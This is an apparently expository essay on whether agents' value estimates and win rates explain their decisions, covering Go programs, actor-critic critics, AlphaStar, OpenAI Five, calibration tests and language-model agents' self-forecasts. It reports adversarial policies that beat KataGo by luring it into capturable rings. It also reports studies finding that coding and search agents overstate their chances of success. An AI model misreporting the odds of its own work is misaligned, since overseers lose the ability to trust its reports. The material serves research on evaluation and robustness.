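In practice, though, estimates contain errors, so the same value can fit two plans even when their rewards differ. Suppose going up twice yields a reward of 2.1, going down twice yields 2, and a half-trained agent estimates the value of the starting state as 2.05. The agent may be planning to go up twice and underestimating the reward, or planning to go down twice and overestimating it.

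The proof also assumes that the observer sees very little. Someone who had the action values for both steps, and knew how the agent breaks ties, could trace its route through the table. If the agent takes the first action listed when two are equal, it goes up, where the values are 2 for up and 1 for down, and then goes up again. This works because nothing in the example is random. In blackjack, the action values show whether the agent will take another card, but not its estimate of the chance of going bust.

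There may be no single plan to recover. Yau and colleagues mention longer chains of such choices, in which several later states can contribute to the same estimate. An agent that sometimes went up twice during training and sometimes went down twice would have learned its value of 2 from both routes, so the 2 would not stand for either one alone.

A program that searches and saves its principal variation avoids part of the problem, because an investigator can read the expected line of play instead of inferring it from the value. But the line ends where the search ended. If it runs for 12 moves and the value network gives the final position 62%, the investigator still doesn't know what kind of game that 62% represents. Belief maps and reward decomposition also reduce the ambiguity by recording expected events or consequences along with the total.

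Yau and colleagues conclude that no post-hoc method could produce explanations of this kind. This conclusion goes further than their proof, which concerns what people can infer from values. They explicitly exclude the internal computations that lead an agent to a particular value, where other researchers have looked for a network's reasons.

In *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023) extract interactions between stones from a Go program's value network so that people can learn from them. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* examines how Leela Zero, another strong Go program, evaluates ladders. A ladder is a zigzag chase across the board in which the fleeing stones escape only if they reach a friendly stone before the edge. The study found that a very small set of the network's components is causally responsible for this evaluation.

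This is good evidence that researchers can recover some of the reasons for a network's judgements after training. But a judgement about ladders is only one part of evaluating the whole board, and in a program that searches, the final win rate also depends on many other positions. The theorem is a sound objection to treating a value alone as a record of the agent's plan, but it doesn't rule out recovering the plan or the reasons from other evidence.

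### Why a probability may not satisfy people

Another of Miller's main findings is that referring to causes in an explanation is more effective than referring to probabilities or statistical relationships. He sums this up as "Probabilities probably don't matter", though he also says that truth and likelihood do matter. People find a statistical generalisation unsatisfying when it comes without a causal explanation of why it holds.

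A passenger who asks why her train is late will not be satisfied to hear that 60% of trains on the line are late. She would be happier to hear that the line has a single track and trains have to wait for one another. Similarly, a Go player who asks why an AI chose a move will not be satisfied to hear that moves like it win 62% of the time.

The statement "The program played the move because it estimated a 62% chance of winning" cites the program's estimate as a cause of the decision, and the probability is only the content of that estimate. Similarly, someone who says "I took my umbrella because I thought rain was 80% likely" has given a good causal explanation. Miller's finding therefore doesn't disqualify a number as an explanation if it helped produce the choice.

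The player may be dissatisfied again when she asks why the program estimated 62%. If the only answer is that similar positions led to a win 62% of the time in training, she is left with the bare generalisation. She wants to hear that White's group cannot escape, or that Black must answer a threat and loses the initiative.

Numbers attached to such events are better explanations. "Braking was better because swerving had a much worse collision score" still rests on an estimate, but it gives a reason that a driver would recognise. Miller's point is therefore an objection to a bare probability, and linking the number to a consequence or a line of play can at least partly overcome it.

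Miller's review also concentrates on everyday explanations of particular decisions to ordinary people. An engineer checking whether a planner underestimated a risk may need the same probability that would frustrate a passenger. Miller warns against trusting engineers' sense of a good explanation, because the people who understand a decision model best are badly placed to judge what helps lay users.

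Another of his findings partly supports treating the number as an explanation. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event and usually pick one or two causes from a great many, so leaving out nearly everything the program computed does not disqualify a win rate as an explanation. However, people would seldom pick the win rate as one of those causes.

### The argument among Go scholars

Egri-Nagy and Törmänen write that a Go program cannot explain its moves beyond giving an estimated win probability and possibly a score. The word "beyond" suggests that they count the number as an explanation, though a thin one. They think the principal variation helps most when a player could have thought of the idea but missed a key move later in the sequence. More often, the program chooses a move by judging the whole board in a way that is difficult to put into human terms.

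They describe an awkward case in which a strong player makes good moves throughout, but the program's are slightly better. If each of her 100 moves loses 0.3 points, she ends up 30 points behind without having made a mistake anyone could identify. Even a correct explanation of each difference might teach her nothing she could use in another game.

Egri-Nagy and Törmänen argue that human teachers still have something to offer because they, unlike programs, can explain why a move is good or bad. Yet they also observe that Go players find it hard to put their knowledge into words, and often fall back on "it felt right" instead of an explanation. A program's 62% may be no worse an explanation than that. But unlike a program that outputs only a percentage, a good teacher can usually say more when a student presses for details.

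The reasons for earlier programs' moves were easier to understand. GnuGo chose moves with the help of patterns that people could read and edit, so a developer could often identify the tactical idea behind a move. But as the developers added patterns, the patterns interacted unpredictably and could make the program play worse. Björnsson, a computer scientist at Reykjavik University, makes the related complaint that in chess, the pursuit of playing strength led to the neglect of explanation.

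Park asks whether DeepMind made its Go programs less explainable when it replaced AlphaGo's two networks with one. He compares the policy network, which suggests moves that might be good, to abduction, which generates hypotheses. He compares the value network, which judges those moves, to inference to the best explanation, which evaluates hypotheses. On this view, a person can follow the division of labour between the two networks. Park argues that a single network can perform both functions, and so rejects an imagined critic's accusation that DeepMind merged the networks to hide this division.

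Park still thinks the critic's suspicion is partly right, because merging the networks made move prediction slightly less accurate. He suggests that researchers who want explainable programs should seriously consider separating the networks again. This is the weakest part of his argument. AlphaGo Zero's single network still outputs move probabilities and a value separately, so a log can include both, and slightly less accurate move prediction doesn't show that people understand the program less well. Park also concedes that nobody has proved AlphaGo more explainable than its successors.

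Park draws a more useful distinction between explainability as such and explainability in use, which depends on who explains what to whom. He suggests that AlphaGo might explain its 156th move to a human opponent with a graph of win rates. The same graph might mean nothing to a beginner. If he is right, whether a number is an explanation depends on the audience and its question. However, he gives no evidence that the graph would help an opponent understand the move better.

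He also quotes a remark by Egri-Nagy and Törmänen that an all-knowing network would give every position a win rate of 0%, 50% or 100%, and that any other figure is a sign of incomplete knowledge. Making a win probability more accurate therefore won't help it explain why a program chose one winning move over another, a limit that score estimates don't have.

### Four theories of explanation

Some philosophers of science have applied accounts of explanation from their field to neural networks. *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, by Prasetya, reports that Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argued in 2021 that neural networks are explainable under four influential accounts. They also argued that, under all four, whether something is an explanation doesn't depend on how complex it is. Whether a Go program's win rates count as an explanation depends heavily on which of the four accounts is used.

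On the deductive-nomological account, an explanation consists of a general law and particular facts that together entail the event. If a program always plays the move with the highest win rate, this rule and the figures of 62% and 55% entail the move, so the log counts as an explanation. But the account is too permissive, because the same rule and the fact that the program played A also entail that A had the higher win rate, and the move doesn't explain the estimate.

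The inductive-statistical account covers explanations based on laws that make an event highly probable but not certain. It can be applied to AlphaGo Zero's training games, where the program chose its early moves at random, with probabilities set by the visit counts. If the counts gave move A an 82% chance and move B a 3% chance, then on this account they would explain a choice of A but not a choice of B, even though an engineer would know just as much about how B was chosen.

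Under the causal-mechanical account, an explanation traces the processes that led to the event, and under the new mechanist account, it shows how the parts of a system work together to produce it. A win rate is only a late stage in the process that produces a decision, so a satisfactory explanation on either account would have to include the policy network's priors, the course of the search and the evaluations of the positions it reached.

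Páez argues in *Axe the X in XAI* that Erasmus and colleagues are mistaken to think these accounts apply to deep networks as they would to any natural phenomenon. Even if Erasmus and colleagues are right, their conclusion gives little support to treating the percentage alone as an explanation. A complete trace of 1,000 simulations might qualify as an explanation despite its length, but the 62% at the end would be only one part of that trace.

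## When the number did not drive the decision

The win rate at the end of a Go program's search is at least part of what produced the move. Some other agents log a value that played no part in the choice, and the log entry looks the same. Whether a logged value helps explain a decision therefore depends on how the agent uses its computations to choose an action.

### How directly the value causes the action

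A Q-learning agent computes an action value for every available action and takes the action with the highest value, except when it acts at random during training to try actions it would otherwise neglect. Its logged values don't explain the random choices, but they directly explain the others, provided the log also records which steps were random.

A search program uses the value alongside its priors. In AlphaZero, one network supplies both, the value from its "value head" and the priors from its "policy head", as *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) calls them. A logged win rate shows that the value contributed to the move, but not that it decided it. Values also affect later games, because AlphaZero learns its priors from the visit counts of earlier searches, as *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) describes. AlphaZero may then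 play a move mainly because the move has a high prior, and the values that raised that prior are in the records of old training games, if those records still exist.

In an actor-critic agent, the policy (the actor) chooses every action and the critic only helps to train it. Training makes an action more likely if it did better than the critic predicted for that situation, and less likely if it did worse. The difference is the advantage:

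$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

After training, an engineer could delete the critic without changing how the agent acts. If the engineer keeps the critic running and logs its output, the log records what the critic predicted but not why the policy acted.

Some language models are trained without a critic. GRPO, a method for training them to reason, has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If three of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.375, so each correct answer scores 0.625 above it and each wrong one 0.375 below. GRPO then rescales these differences. Every word of an answer gets the same credit, including the bad steps in an answer that came out right. The figures in a chart of such a model's chance of success at each step must therefore come from something other than a critic used in its training.

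| Agent | What picks the action | What a logged value shows |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The highest action value | Why the agent took this action, unless it was exploring |
| Search program | Visit counts, which depend on values and priors | One of several causes |
| Actor-critic | The policy alone | What the critic predicted |
| Language model trained with GRPO | The policy alone | An outsider's estimate |

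The training method alone doesn't show whether a value estimate drove a decision, so an investigator has to find out how the deployed system chose its output. Suppose a developer has a language model write ten answers and uses the critic from training to pick the one that users see. The critic then determines the choice, although it would not have been used if the model had written only one answer.

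### Good policies with poor critics

A critic's number need not be close to the policy's reasons, even though the policy learned with the critic's help. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) found that the critics of simulated walking robots were off by about 50% from the true value. The critics had learned to match their training targets well, but those targets contained the critics' own earlier estimates, and matching them did not lead to the true value.

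A critic this inaccurate can still be very useful, because of how training uses it. The agent adjusts its policy in the direction

$$\hat{g} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\big(Q(s_t,a_t) - b(s_t)\big)\Big]$$

where θ stands for the policy's parameters and *b* is a baseline, usually the critic's estimate for the state. The baseline is the same for every action, so subtracting it leaves the average adjustment unchanged and only reduces the noise. Say two actions bring returns of 101 and 99. Without a baseline, each adjustment strongly favours whichever action the agent happened to try. With the correct baseline of 100, the adjustments are +1 and −1. With a baseline of 50, they are 51 and 49, which is still half the noise. Ilyas and colleagues found that agents without any baseline earned almost ten times less reward.

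Marchesini and Amato (2023), in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, also report that critics fit the actual return poorly. They searched among slightly altered copies of the critic for a better one, and the resulting policies achieved higher returns.

For explanation, ranking matters more than accuracy. A critic could overestimate every value by half and still rank the best action first. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested how well a critic ranked the steps of a language model learning to solve competition mathematics with PPO, a common actor-critic method. They measured the true value of a step by having the model continue from that point 256 times and counting how often it reached the right answer. They then sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest value. For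 most of the training, the critic did hardly better than the 20% expected from guessing.

The critic scored well on the usual check, explained variance, which is the share of the variation in results that its predictions account for. Its score was between 0.7 and 0.9 across the tasks. A critic can score this high just by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones. Suppose the model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and single steps move these chances up or down by 5 percentage points. A critic that outputs 90% throughout the first solution and 10% throughout the second accounts for about 98% of the variation in the true values, but it cannot rank any two steps of the same solution.

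Noise in the reference values can't explain why the critic failed. With 256 continuations, the standard error near 50% is about 3 points, which is enough to change the order of steps that are almost equally good. But Kazemnejad and colleagues also estimated values from just nine continuations per step, and these estimates identified the best step with high accuracy throughout training.

Newer critics have the same problem. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, checked whether a PPO critic's estimate at least moves in the same direction as the chance of success. It did so 50.34% of the time early in training and 45.91% at the end. In one example, the model followed a correct step with the false claim that an equation had only one solution. Its measured chance of success dropped by 99 points, while the critic's estimate rose by almost 4.

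Wang and colleagues built a critic that adds up changes along the answer, using a relation that follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\operatorname{logit} V(s_{t+1}) - \operatorname{logit} V(s_t) = \log \frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{failure})}$$

A policy may often take a step that has a low value, meaning a low chance of eventual success. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving a problem, and a certain careless step occurs in 20% of its successful continuations and 80% of its failed ones. Its chance of success is then 20% if it takes the careless step and 80% if it does something else. An agent that chose by value would never take that step, but the model takes it half the time.

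In a test with a fixed policy, the new critic got the direction right 52.7% of the time, against 50.7% for a standard critic with the same training loss. Yet training with it raised average mathematics scores by 7.0 points on one model and 8.4 on another. So a critic can improve training even when its estimates are of almost no use for explaining single steps.

Both papers propose a replacement for the standard critic, so the researchers had an incentive to show that it performs badly, although Kazemnejad and colleagues tuned PPO extensively before the comparison. The experiments in both papers also used fairly small models on problems with a checkable answer, and critics for other tasks may rank actions better.

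Poor critics also undermine explanations built on them. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, summarise a policy as a graph of situations that the agent treats alike. Their method first groups situations by the action taken, then keeps splitting the groups until no feature makes much difference to the value within a group. The method assumes that an agent probably treats situations of similar value similarly. If the value comes from a critic that the policy doesn't use to choose actions, the later splits may reflect differences in the critic's estimates that have no effect on the agent's behaviour. Beechey and colleagues similarly warn about studies that divide a value estimate among features and treat the result as an explanation of behaviour.

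### AlphaStar's critic could see the opponent

A critic can also be a bad source of reasons because it may use information that the policy didn't have. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, reached Grandmaster level in 2019. Players of this game see only what their own units see, and AlphaStar's policy had to play under that restriction. But its critic used information from both sides, "during training only", as Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. In a simplified test against fixed opponents, the agent won 82% of its games if its critic had the opponent's information and 22% if it didn't.

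Suppose that in a training game the opponent secretly builds an air fleet while AlphaStar builds ground troops, and the critic, which can see the fleet, puts AlphaStar's chance of winning at 35%. The policy had no access to the fleet, so anyone who read the 35% as AlphaStar's own assessment would wrongly conclude that it had ignored a known danger. If the opponent has a hidden fleet in half the games that look like this from AlphaStar's side, and AlphaStar has an 85% chance of winning the other half, the right estimate given what it could see was 60%. That is also the fairer figure for judging the decision, because AlphaStar could not have known about the fleet.

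The critic was one of several influences on AlphaStar's policy. The policy first learned to imitate human games, and later training penalised it for departing from that imitation. In part of the training, AlphaStar also earned a reward for following a strategy taken from a human game. It may therefore construct a building early because human players do, and a value estimate would not show this, whether or not it used the opponent's information.

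### Readouts and outside evaluators

Researchers can also extract a win probability from an agent that doesn't use one. They record the agent's internal activity over many games and train a small model, known as a probe or decoder, to predict the result from it. OpenAI did this with OpenAI Five, its program for the team game Dota 2. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) describes decoders that predict the winner and which objectives each team will take. The predictions about objectives improved as OpenAI Five trained, so its internal state came to contain more information about its future plans.

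*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) follows the win probability through the first game of the match against the human world champions. About 18 minutes in, OpenAI Five killed three human heroes in a row, gathered its own heroes in the middle of the map and announced a 95% chance of victory. The probability had dropped earlier, when the program unexpectedly lost three heroes in quick succession. A graph of the probability is a good summary of the game, and a viewer who doesn't know Dota can use it to find the turning points.

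The 95% win probability is much weaker as an explanation of why OpenAI Five marched down the middle. OpenAI replayed the same game through successive versions of a second agent from a separate training run. As that agent's training progressed, its win probabilities converged on those of the program that had played. The second agent made none of the decisions in the game but produced nearly the same curve, as one would expect if the curve measures the state of the game. The 95% may have influenced the march, but a decoder can only show that the information was present in the program's internal state, not that the policy used it.

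An estimate computed after a decision, such as a second Go search or a crash reconstruction, can't have influenced it. The estimate from 256 continuations in VinePPO is another example. It can locate the step where a solution went wrong more reliably than the model's own critic can, but the model did not have that estimate when it wrote the step.

### Changing the value and watching the action

The swap test for the Go log works for any of these agents. An investigator changes the value, holds everything else fixed and sees whether the action changes. Before changing the value, the investigator restores the agent with the same weights, input and random seed, and checks that it repeats the original action. If it doesn't, something is missing from the record, and the investigator couldn't tell whether a later change in the action came from the new value.

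The next step is to overwrite the value and nothing else. In AlphaZero, the value head and the policy head share most of one network, so changing the shared layers would also alter the priors. The investigator therefore has to change the output of the value head, at every evaluation from the first simulation onwards. In a Q-learning agent, the investigator only needs to raise the value of the rejected action above that of the chosen one. If the agent switches to that action, its values determined the choice. If an actor-critic agent brakes whether its critic outputs −6, 0 or 50, the critic's output did not affect the decision to brake. The same would be true of a planner's values if something other than the planner made the car stop.

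Testing a value with a single small change can wrongly suggest that it had no effect on the decision. Suppose a search program gives move A both a high prior and a high value. Taking 5 points off A's value may leave the move unchanged because the high prior makes up for the loss, while taking off 15 makes the program switch. Some rules also respond only at a threshold. AlphaGo's limit for resigning was 10%, so lowering its estimates from 40% to 30% could never show that they controlled resignation. It is therefore better to try changes of several sizes and report where the action changes.

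If the policy picks actions at random and nobody saved the seed, the investigator has to compare how often each action occurs with the original value and with the altered one. If a car brakes in 700 of 1,000 runs with the original value and in 690 of 1,000 with the altered one, the comparison has not shown an effect, because chance alone often produces a difference of that size.

Overwriting a decoder's output can't change the agent's decision, because the agent doesn't use that output. The experiment has to alter the internal activity that the decoder reads. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues did this with the policy network of LCZero, playing without search. A probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where the network found a single best line. When they replaced parts of the network's internal activity with activity from an altered position, the squares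 involved in those future moves had an unusually strong effect on its current move. A 2025 follow-up, *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, found that the network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varied greatly between positions. For such a network, "it sacrificed the knight because of the rook move two turns later" may be a faithful explanation, even though the win rate from its value head is not.

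Changing a critic's output after training doesn't affect an actor-critic agent's actions, but changing the critic before training can produce a different agent, as in the experiments where robots were trained without a baseline or AlphaStar's critic was trained without information about the opponent. A critic can therefore help explain how an agent developed its habits. To show this for a particular habit, someone would have to retrain the agent with a different critic and check whether the habit still appeared.

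## How miscalibration arises, how it is tested and what it spoils

Changing a value estimate and checking whether the action changes can show that the estimate drove the decision, but not that the estimate was right. When an agent acts on a wrong estimate, its log accurately records how it made a bad choice. AlphaGo's only loss to Lee Sedol is the best-known example.

### Eight moves late in game 4

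AlphaGo had won the first three games of the 2016 match when Lee impressed the commentators with move 78 of the fourth. Demis Hassabis, who led the team that built AlphaGo, said that its reply, move 79, was a mistake, but that the program "thought" it was doing well until move 87 (NPR, 2016). He then clarified that by "thought" he meant only the output of the value network, which was around 70% at move 79 and fell sharply at move 87. AlphaGo never recovered and eventually resigned.

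DeepMind's Aja Huang suggested possible causes in a talk that June, according to notes in wineandgolover's forum thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*. The answer may have been too deep in the search tree, the value network may have been weak, or the training set may have contained too few similar positions. These causes can work together. If the refutation of a move lies beyond the end of the search, the estimate depends on how AlphaGo evaluates the positions there, and a network trained on few such positions will evaluate them like others that look similar. As the game goes on, the refutation gets closer to the position on the board, and the estimate collapses when the search reaches it.

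Huang said the latest version had fixed the problem. One forum member gathered from the talk that DeepMind had mostly just trained the program for longer.

The professional Go player Michael Redmond reviewed the game and became convinced that Lee's move 78 didn't work (Garlock, 2016, *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*). If he was right, AlphaGo had a good reply, and 70% may have been a fair estimate until it played the wrong move. The error would then be in its estimates for that move and the positions that followed.

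This matters to anyone who reviews a game by looking for sudden drops in the win rate. In AlphaGo's own record of game 4, the drop comes at move 87, eight moves after the mistake. Finding the mistake requires a more accurate evaluation, such as one from a strong professional or a later version of the program.

### Positions unlike those in training

After Huang's talk, someone asked how many more holes like this AlphaGo's network had. Outsiders couldn't find out because DeepMind never released the program, but they could examine KataGo. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program specifically to beat it. The attacker loses to amateurs, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which they estimate KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. With ten million visits per move,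 KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was typically above 99%. The estimate then collapsed, often only one move before the capture. In some games it swung wildly before settling on a loss. The attacker's estimates of the same games were less confident and changed much more slowly.

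More search helped KataGo somewhat but did not fix the problem. Averaging thousands of evaluations removes errors that differ from one position to the next. But if the network misjudges a ring that appears in nearly all the positions in the search tree, the average is wrong too.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon won hardly any games, but after more training it was winning 47% of them again at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences, and none of them withstood newly trained attackers:

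- KataGo's own training on ring positions had continued, but a new attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 visits.
- Nine rounds of training an attacker and a defender in turn produced a version of KataGo that could beat the earlier attackers. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of its games against it at 512 visits.
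- A program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, also lost to ring attacks.

Changing the type of network didn't help, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program trained only against itself is unlikely to explore positions that neither side would try to reach.

An overall check of KataGo's calibration could easily miss the problem. Suppose KataGo is perfectly calibrated against ordinary opponents, but one in a thousand of the games in which it reports 99% is against such an attacker. Over 10,000 games with that report, it would win about 98.9% instead of 99%, a difference that chance alone could produce. Calibration depends on the mix of games as well as on the program, and an opponent can change that mix.

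### Why the winning estimate is usually too high

Estimates can also mislead without any strange positions, simply because the agent picks the highest one. Suppose an agent has ten actions, each truly worth 0.50, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten is not:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{highest estimate}] \approx 0.50 + 1.54 \times 0.05 \approx 0.577$$

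The second-highest estimate averages about 0.550, so a contrastive explanation would show one action leading another by nearly three percentage points when the two are equally good.

Smith and Winkler (2006) call this *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example, a decision-maker chooses among three options that each have a true value of zero, using estimates with a standard deviation of one. The expected disappointment is 0.85. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected some of their other figures, but the expected disappointment still shrinks as the true values move apart. If one action is far better than the rest, the agent will choose it despite errors in the estimates, and its estimate is then no more likely to be too high than too low. The distortion is therefore worst in close decisions, which are often the ones people ask about.

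In Q-learning the error also spreads, because each update uses the highest estimate in the next state as its target. If that target is 0.077 too high, the value the agent learns for the previous state is also too high. With no discount and a new error of the same size at each step, the estimate would be about 0.15 too high two steps back and 0.23 too high three steps back.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, attributed such overestimates to function approximators, such as neural networks, that aren't flexible enough to fit the true values. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, showed that inaccurate action values can cause overestimates whatever the source of the inaccuracy.

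Double Q-learning reduces this overestimation by keeping two sets of estimates, one to choose the action and the other to value it. In the example with ten equal actions, a second, independent estimate of the action with the highest first estimate would average 0.50. Double DQN, van Hasselt and colleagues' version for neural networks, chooses the action with the current network and values it with an older copy of that network. The two networks share much of their history and so presumably many of their errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the remedy as only partial.

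A driving planner that picks the trajectory with the lowest estimated risk has the same problem in reverse, since the lowest of many noisy estimates tends to be too low. The bias is smaller if the errors are correlated. For example, when two trajectories pass the same cyclist, a wrong prediction of where the cyclist is heading may raise or lower both estimates.

One can correct for selection by moving each estimate towards what is typical, and moving the unreliable ones further. If true values in similar cases have mean μ and standard deviation τ, and an estimate *x* has an error with standard deviation σ, the corrected value is

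$$\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(x - \mu)$$

If candidate moves in one kind of Go position have an average win chance of 55%, with a standard deviation of 3 points, each new estimate can be corrected by moving it toward 55%, and further if its error is larger. A move estimated at 62% with an error of 1 point is corrected to 61.3%. A rival estimated at 64% with an error of 5 points is corrected to 57.4%, which reverses the order of the two moves. KataGo's lower confidence bound similarly favours the well-searched move. Readers can't make this correction from a log that lists the two percentages without their errors.

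### How language-model agents forecast their own success

Many language-model agents have no value estimate to log, but developers can ask them how likely they are to succeed. The answers may or may not influence what the agents do. Since late 2025, several groups have measured how accurate these answers are.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 100 software repair tasks. A second copy of the same model then read each finished repair and estimated the probability that it worked. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked for a forecast before the agent acted, on tasks that involve typing commands into a terminal. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had five models search the web for answers to hard questions and state their confidence at every step.

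| Study | Model | Time of forecast | Actual success | Forecast too high by |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2-Codex | After the work | 35% | 38 points |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | After the work | 22% | 55 points |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | After the work | 27% | 34 points |
| Suvarna and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | Before the work | 73% | 13 points |
| | Tmax-9B | Before the work | 55% | 22 points |
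| | Qwen3.5-9B | Before the work | 42% | 38 points |
| Li and colleagues | Average of five models | Halfway | 31% | 46 points |
| | | At the end | 31% | 34 points |

The forecast in every row is too high, but the rows aren't comparable with one another, because the tasks differ in difficulty and a model that succeeds 73% of the time can't overestimate its success rate by more than 27 points. In one of Suvarna and colleagues' terminal tasks, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved the task in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

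Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a finished repair raises the assessor's forecast because it looks plausible. The assessor gave an 85% chance of success to one failed repair, a small, sensible-looking addition to a program. When told to look for bugs first, it noticed that another part of the program would drop the new information before it reached the user, and gave 25%. For Claude and Gemini, looking for bugs lowered the forecasts more for bad repairs than for good ones, though these differences could be due to chance. For GPT, it lowered both about equally, so the forecasts fell without becoming more informative.

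Li and colleagues explain the halfway forecasts differently. Their agents often abandon one line of search for another, averaging 8.5 switches per attempt on one set of questions. An agent's 70% at step 1 may describe a search that it abandons at step 3, in which case the forecast has little to do with how the attempt ends. In command-line tasks, where early actions leave lasting changes and the agents switch less often, halfway confidence predicted the result better.

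Forecasts made during a task can be too low as well as too high. When Kaddour and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 assess attempts in progress, its average forecast of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below the true rate of 27%. The forecasts fell for both successful and failed attempts. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found the opposite trend in the Claude Sonnet models, which became more overconfident as they worked through coding tasks. The results may differ because Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent itself, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate assessor and told it to consider signs of confusion.

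### Measuring calibration

The usual way to show calibration is a reliability diagram. It groups forecasts into ranges, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plots each group's average forecast against how often the event happened. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. In Kaddour and colleagues' diagram for Gemini, forecasts near 100% correspond to a success rate of only about 20%.

The expected calibration error reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal, with each group weighted by its size:

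$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\big|\,\text{average forecast}_k - \text{success rate}_k\,\big|$$

Here *n*<sub>k</sub> is the number of cases in group *k* and *N* is the total number of cases. Chance alone makes this error positive. With 100 cases spread evenly over ten groups, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an error of about 0.10, so an error of 0.12 would be little evidence of miscalibration. Kaddour and colleagues report much larger errors for finished repairs, 0.42 for GPT and 0.37 for Claude.

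The Brier score avoids groups. It is the average squared difference between the forecast *c* and the result *Y*, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. If the true probability is *p*, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[(c - Y)^2] = p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$$

The first term is unavoidable, and the second is zero only if the forecaster states the true probability. If the true chance is 60%, the average penalty is 0.24 for a forecast of 60% and 0.33 for a forecast of 90%, so the forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating.

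In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) used this property to train an agent. At every step of a simulated household task, the agent stated its chance of eventual success and received a reward of 1 − (*c* − *Y*)². Four variants of this training, each with an extra term or a different weighting, reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without making the agent worse at the tasks.

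### How many cases a test needs

A single loss is weak evidence about a forecast. If a program loses after forecasting a 90% chance of winning, the loss had a probability of 10% under that forecast. Under a forecast of 60%, it would have had a probability of 40%, which is four times as high. Someone who had thought the two forecasts equally plausible should now give the 60% forecast a probability of 80%, which still leaves 20% for the 90% forecast.

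A hundred games settle much more. A program that is right to give 90% should win about 90 of them, with a standard deviation of 3:

$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.9 \times 0.1} = 3$$

If it wins 78, that count is four standard deviations below expectation, and chance is no longer a reasonable explanation. The 60% forecast also fails, since 78 wins is almost four standard deviations above what it predicts.

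These have to be 100 separate games, because if a program reports about 90% at 50 moves of one game, all 50 forecasts share a single result. Hathidara gives the same warning about agents. Every step of an attempt has the same outcome, so error bars that treat the steps as independent are too narrow.

The evidence of miscalibration in Game 4 comes from analysis of the moves. If AlphaGo's reply at move 79 was a mistake that left it in a losing position, its high estimates after that move were wrong whatever the result. The loss alone isn't evidence, because a loss after an estimate of 70% should happen in three games out of ten.

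For rare events, counting becomes hopeless. Suppose a car company claims that the risk of a fatal crash is at most one in a million per trip. If the risk were exactly that, the chance of three million trips without a death would be

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{3{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-3} \approx 5\%$$

About three million trips without a death would support the claim, at the usual 95% level, that the risk of death is below one in a million per trip. A car with a risk of exactly one in a million would fail this test 95% of the time, so a car must be considerably safer than that to have a good chance of passing. If one death occurs, the company needs about 4.7 million trips in total. A major software update can also make the earlier trips poor evidence about the new version.

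An engineer can test parts of the estimate sooner by checking the Munich planner's forecasts of where other road users will be in two seconds against where they are two seconds later, many thousands of times a day. But a collision risk of 0.00003 depends on the far edge of the predicted distribution, where hardly any of those observations fall. Forecasts that are accurate for cyclists' ordinary movements can therefore still be wrong about sudden swerves.

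Explanations that compare two actions also depend on the estimate for the action the agent rejected. In Go, one can test that estimate by having the program play 1,000 games from the position after the rejected move. The result still depends on the choice of opponent. If KataGo plays both sides of a position with a ring, neither side may find the capture, and the games would seem to confirm an estimate that a human attacker could refute.

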